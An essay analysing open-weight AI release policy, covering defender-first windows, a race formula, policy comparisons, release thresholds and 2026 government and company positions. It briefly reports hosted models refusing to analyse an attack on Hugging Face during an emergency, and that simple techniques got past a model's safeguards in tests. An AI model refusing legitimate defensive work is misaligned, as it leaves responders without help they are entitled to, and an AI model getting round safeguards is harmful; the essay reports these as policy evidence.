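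Publishing can also help adversaries more than defenders. If adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 2 and defenders at 0.5, but the model is five times as useful for attack as for defence, publishing adds slightly more to the adversaries' abilities after a year. If defenders find substitutes faster, at a rate of 1.5 against 0.2, publishing adds nearly four times as much to the adversaries.

Adversaries may not be faster in practice. A spy agency can steal weights more easily than a water utility can, but many substitutes are open-weight models that reach everyone on the same day. Not everyone can use them, though. Moonshot recommends at least 64 data-centre chips to run Kimi K3, so a small hospital can download it but can't do much with it. When Commey added delays in putting a model to use to the main example, publishing immediately with safeguards beat the defender-first window only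 if defenders started using the model sooner than sophisticated adversaries did.

For catastrophic risk, I think the opportunistic group matters more than its name suggests.

Bostrom worries about people who want mass death and have no government behind them, and they would mostly lack a substitute for a withheld model. A state agency that already has a substitute loses nothing when a developer withholds a model, but it probably doesn't want a catastrophe. Withholding can therefore delay some of the most dangerous people even if it fails against the most capable adversaries. A rich and patient cult like Aum Shinrikyo would be harder to delay.

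### Can defenders finish in time?

A defender-first window helps only if defenders have protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the developer publishes the weights. Let m be the rate at which selected defenders deploy protection, s the rate at which adversaries find a substitute, and t the length of the window in years. The chance that defenders finish in time is

m/(m + s) × (1 − e^(−(m + s)t))

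The first part is the chance that defenders win a race with no time limit. For example, if deployments arrive at a rate of 3 a year and substitutes at 1 a year, a deployment comes first three times out of four. The second part is the chance that at least one side finishes before the window closes.

Commey works through a discouraging case in which defenders need two years on average (m = 0.5), adversaries need three months (s = 4), and the window lasts a year. The first part of the formula is 0.5/4.5, or 11.1%, and the second is 98.9%, so the defenders' chance of finishing in time is about 11%. Extending the window indefinitely would barely help, because the first part limits the chance to one in nine.

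The measured lag in hacking ability suggests a less extreme case. If adversaries rely on open-weight models and wait five and a half months on average, s is about 2.2. In Commey's main example, m is 2.5, so selected defenders take just under five months. Hospitals, which take 471 days on average to install fixes, would have an m of about 0.77.

| Length of the window | Selected defenders (m = 2.5) | Hospitals (m = 0.77) |
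|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 9% | 3% |
| Three months | 37% | 14% |
| Six months | 48% | 20% |
| One year | 53% | 25% |
| No limit | 53% | 26% |

Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for about two weeks. On these figures, that would have given even fast defenders less than a one in ten chance. Most of the benefit of a delay comes in the first six months. Holding the weights back longer adds little, since adversaries will probably have found a substitute by then.

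With no time limit, only the ratio of m to s matters. Doubling the speed at which defenders deploy protection therefore has the same effect as doubling adversaries' wait, and either would raise the 53% to about 69%. Governments have spent years trying to lengthen the wait through chip controls. Paying for faster repairs in hospitals and water utilities might well be cheaper, and it doesn't need China's cooperation.

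These percentages are rough guides. Commey warns that the lag between two models' releases isn't the same as the time a particular attacker needs to get and use one of them. The formula also assumes that a substitute is as likely to appear tomorrow as on any other day. That suits theft or leaks, but competitors' releases are more predictable. If every adversary had to wait exactly five and a half months, selected defenders with no other deadline would finish in time in 68% of cases, and hospitals in 30%.

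Even at the better figure, about a third of deployments would come too late. The others could still prevent most of the damage from ordinary cybercrime if they protected the most valuable targets.

### Four policies, no overall winner

Commey compares the four policies by adding up their benefits over time and subtracting the harm, with an extra penalty for the open-weight policies because nobody can recall the weights. In the main example, a defender-first window of about 21 months scores best, narrowly ahead of open weights with safeguards, followed by controlled access and then minimal restrictions. The 21 months shouldn't be taken as advice, because Commey capped windows at two years and the best one came close to that limit.

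Each policy is best under some conditions. Minimal restrictions work best when opportunistic misuse is so rare that safeguards mainly hinder defenders. Open weights with safeguards work best when misuse is moderate, and the defender-first window works best when there is more. Controlled access works best when misuse is severe and adversaries are slow to find substitutes.

Commey then varied thirteen inputs across 2,048 combinations, and repeated the exercise with wider ranges for each input.

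| Policy | Share of combinations it wins | Share with wider ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights with safeguards | 44% | 33% |
| Defender-first window | 31% | 24% |
| Controlled access | 18% | 32% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | 7% | 11% |

With narrower ranges, controlled access comes out best in only 8% of combinations. So an analyst can make permanent restriction look like a fringe position or one of the two leading options by changing how extreme the assumptions can be. The shares aren't probabilities that a policy is right, and Commey doesn't present them that way. All the inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured the important ones.

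The exercise is more useful for showing which assumptions matter. Controlled access comes out best in 2.5% of combinations in the quarter with the least opportunistic misuse and 38% in the quarter with the most. Its share changes much less between the slowest and fastest adversaries, falling from 25% to 13%. The debate about open weights has concentrated on how far open models lag behind closed ones, but the harm casual attackers would do seems to matter at least as much, as do the everyday benefits of open models and the dangers of keeping a model under one company's control.

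Commey discounts the future at 35% a year and never varies that rate. This less visible assumption favours publishing, because harm ten years from now counts for only about 3% as much as harm today. The rate may be reasonable for ransomware, since software changes quickly, but it is much harder to defend for a pandemic or a lasting dictatorship, and the released weights will still be available in ten years.

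How well the safeguards work is also uncertain. In the main example, removable refusals prevent 62% of opportunistic misuse and make the model 13% less useful to defenders. Refusals that an expert can remove may still deter people who don't know how to remove them, which is a good reason to include them. But simple techniques usually got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in Anthropic's tests, so 62% may be too high.

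### Using the delay

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between the first sign of a dangerous capability and its general availability.

Toner accepts that AI could help terrorists do enormous damage, perhaps with a single attack. But any fixed level of AI ability keeps getting cheaper to reach, so a ban on it would have to cover more and more people. She compares this to a world where a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large plot of land because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She thinks controls on the largest computing clusters are more realistic.

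Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying wide release, which Toner supports for limited periods, and researchers can lengthen it by forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier. If tests in January show that by June models will probably be able to help novices make a pathogen, defenders gain five months without any developer delaying a release. Governments could use the time to screen DNA orders, stockpile protective equipment and help power companies secure their systems.

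Toner worries that the buffer in her proposal may be too short, or that a new technique could suddenly make already downloaded models much more dangerous. The first worry has become more serious since she wrote. She described a gap of a couple of years between when an ability needs a world-class cluster and when it can run on a gaming laptop, but Epoch AI later estimated a year or less. Toner also doesn't claim that buffers would help against AI systems that escape human control.

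*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) offers a more systematic list of what to do with the time. It distinguishes avoidance, which makes harmful use harder or less attractive, from defence, which prevents the initial damage from harmful use, and remedy, which limits the consequences. For an attack on a power grid, avoidance might mean international agreements to prosecute the attackers, defence might mean using AI to find and patch flaws, and remedy might mean backup generators in hospitals and drills for restarting the grid.

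Avoidance, defence and remedy can all lower the yearly rate of catastrophe without reducing the number of people who have the capability. Avoidance reduces how often people attempt harm, defence reduces how often they succeed, and remedy can limit the damage from what would otherwise have been a catastrophe.

Bernardi and colleagues want society to repeat a cycle of forecasting risks, choosing responses, carrying them out and measuring whether they work. They define resilience as the capacity to keep doing this. The cycle is a sensible way to organize the work, but governments took decades to act on the dangers of smoking, and AI capabilities spread in months. The cycle also relies on learning from what goes wrong, and a sufficiently deadly virus might do most of its damage before anyone could learn from it. Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that some harm may be permanent and that institutions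 may be too slow.

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan go further in an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that restricting access relies on a single barrier, which one breakthrough in cheap training could defeat, while resilience spreads defences across society. They expect restrictions to delay the spread of advanced AI by a few months at most. For a longer delay, governments would have to control open weights, hosted models and perhaps research itself, and they might never give those powers back.

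Kapoor and Narayanan's best historical example is software that automatically searches for flaws in other software. These tools have outperformed people for years and anyone could download them, yet they have mostly helped defenders. The early internet is a more mixed example, since the two admit that teenagers could bring down major websites for a while before defences improved. In biology, they propose intervening at later stages, such as when people buy materials or order DNA.

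But somebody has to pay for resilience and organize it. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the US government is bad at such coordinated work and has done little of it so far. If that continues, rejecting restrictions would leave the country with neither restrictions nor resilience. The table of windows also suggests that a few months can be valuable to defenders who are ready to use them.

Toner's practical disagreement with Kapoor and Narayanan is fairly small. Toner would accept a short delay, while they allow that restrictions might help in the short run and object mainly to relying on them. Even Anthropic's proposals for regulating AI include resilience measures such as early-warning systems for disease, protective equipment and better security for old software, according to The Decoder.

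### Release thresholds

A capability threshold ties the release decision to what a model can do. The developer can publish the model freely unless it crosses the threshold, in which case the developer has to add safeguards, restrict access or hold the model back.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, describes how the company applied such a threshold. OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The company released Astra with stronger safeguards rather than withholding it. The threshold therefore affected the conditions of release, and such conditions are easier to impose for a company that hosts its model than for one that publishes the weights.

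Thresholds have the advantage of being set before anyone knows which company will cross them. But Commey points out that the right decision can differ for two equally capable models. Withholding the first model of its kind delays everyone, but if attackers can already download one just as good, withholding another mainly deprives defenders. A threshold that ignored substitutes could therefore do harm, while one that took full account of them could be too permissive, because each developer could cite the last release to justify the next.

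Measuring a model's capabilities is also difficult. Anthropic couldn't tell whether Mythos 5 had crossed its first threshold for biological weapons, and developers mostly run such tests themselves. Testing also costs money. Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, warns that restrictions may favour large AI companies without stopping sophisticated actors. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, has raised a similar concern about regulatory capture, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Exempting weaker models would spare most small developers, but not one that wanted to publish a very capable model.

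Commey makes the more modest suggestion that every release review should name the people affected, estimate how soon each group would find a substitute, and state what protection defenders will deploy and by when. Reviewers would review the release again if a comparable foreign model appeared or defenders failed to deploy the promised protection. This would make it much easier to tell afterwards whether a claimed head start had been real, though it wouldn't decide hard cases.

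### Who counts as a defender?

The main weakness of vetted access is that it reaches fewer defenders. In Commey's main example, access for a selected group provides about half the defensive reach of open weights, and the real figure could be lower for organizations with old software and no security staff. A better version would fund people to deploy the fixes for these organizations.

Vetting can also fail during an emergency, as Hugging Face found when hosted models refused to analyse the attack on it. Commey proposes an emergency mode that gives identified responders access for a particular incident, with isolated workspaces and logs that nobody can alter undetected. Critical organizations could also follow Hugging Face's advice to keep a model on their own machines, and that model's weights needn't be public. Attackers would try to steal the credentials for either system, so both would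 need testing before an emergency.

Someone also has to choose which defenders get early access. Anthropic and OpenAI chose them until July 2026, when the Trump administration began dictating which organizations could have it, according to ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report based on two unnamed sources. A White House official told CNBC that the White House doesn't approve private companies' releases.

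A government choosing who gets early access to a powerful model would know better than a company which power stations and hospitals matter most. But it could also favour its allies and exclude its political enemies. Published criteria and a right of appeal would reduce that risk, which is part of the wider problem of concentrated power.

The same month, the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that receives reports of flaws found using AI, checks them and passes them to the organizations affected. This could help defenders who never use the model themselves. Commey notes that the announcement gave no figures for how quickly anyone repaired the flaws.

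### Where the main players stood in late 2026

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposed a ban on open weights but wanted much stricter rules for dangerous models of every kind. In Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models*, published in July, he called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would do nothing about terrorists, since the ban would be unlikely to cover them.

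Amodei proposed three measures instead: keeping advanced chips from China, stopping large-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He admitted that the tests would work only if they were global and included China. He had already argued in June that the government should be able to block dangerous models, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported.

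Amodei also disputed the claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His main example was biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while building defences takes years. Anthropic sells closed models and would benefit from rules that slowed its open competitors, though his opposition to a ban goes somewhat against that interest.

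By November, Amodei wanted the most advanced AI itself to progress more slowly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejected a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, and proposed legislation requiring risk assessments, testing, audits, outside evaluators working inside the companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and a controlled pace of progress.

Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its alignment and the security of its weights. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, instead describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models. The difference matters because a company that trains a model without releasing it has exclusive use of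 it, which it wouldn't have if it delayed training.

Slowing down the leading developers while others continue would shorten defender-first windows. If every leading developer delayed by six weeks and open-weight developers did not slow down, a lag of five and a half months would shrink by about a quarter. The loss would be smaller if open-weight developers depended heavily on distilling the leading models. Amodei's chip controls are partly meant to slow open-weight developers, but anyone who wants both a slower frontier and a longer head start needs the followers to slow down at least as much as the leaders.

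Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, was the most prominent defender of open weights. In July he called them essential to adopting AI safely and securely, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia’s CEO Jensen Huang defends open-weight AI models* (2026). On December 1, he told members of the House of Representatives that researchers can use open models to evaluate AI systems and their safety, as EconoTimes' *Nvidia CEO Huang Calls for Support of Open-Source AI Models* reported.

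Huang is right that researchers can learn things from weights that they can't learn through a chat window. But they can learn much of this from models that aren't dangerous, and his argument doesn't deal with Amodei's point about biology. Nvidia also has an obvious interest, since cheaper models could leave customers with more money to spend on its chips.

OpenAI's position was less clear. On July 22, Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic shared a position against open models. Within a week, OpenAI had signed a letter with Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google and dozens of others urging Washington not to restrict open weights, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). The two reports are compatible if OpenAI wanted more scrutiny of open models without a ban. OpenAI (2026) listed "democratization" first among the principles in its June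 policy agenda. In practice, it has published the weights of less capable models, kept the strongest ones hosted, and reserved some abilities for vetted users.

In June, President Trump signed an order that let the government examine certain models during the 30 days before their release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported in August that the resulting framework is voluntary for developers and exempts American open-weight models. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) adds that the framework covers only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities, though the government might include open-weight models later if their capabilities increased sharply.

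The exemption makes some sense because American open-weight models trail the closed ones by months, so the government will usually have tested a more capable model already. But the exemption applies to the only releases that nobody can reverse. If officials discover a jump in capability after a developer has published the weights, adding that model to the framework will achieve very little.

The White House still hadn't published its framework for testing AI models in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. By October, Conner (2026) had described it as a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* and asked which models it covered. Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether officials apply the framework fairly, which matters more if the same administration also decides who gets early access.

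The administration was tougher on Chinese developers. After Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were an option, as Uren reported. The complaint was mainly that Moonshot had distilled American models, not that attackers might misuse Moonshot's own. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) says that by September, Washington had "debated a ban and declined it".

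The Energy Department, meanwhile, was promoting American open-weight models through its Genesis Open Models Initiative. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) wants the government to build on this by promising tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open-weight models meet set standards for performance and safety. Hedlin also suggests that the leading companies sell the right to distil their models.

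This could give hospitals and small companies a safer model to run on their own machines, and methods for making safeguards harder to remove might spread to Chinese developers. It would do less to prevent misuse, because an attacker can choose the least safe model available.
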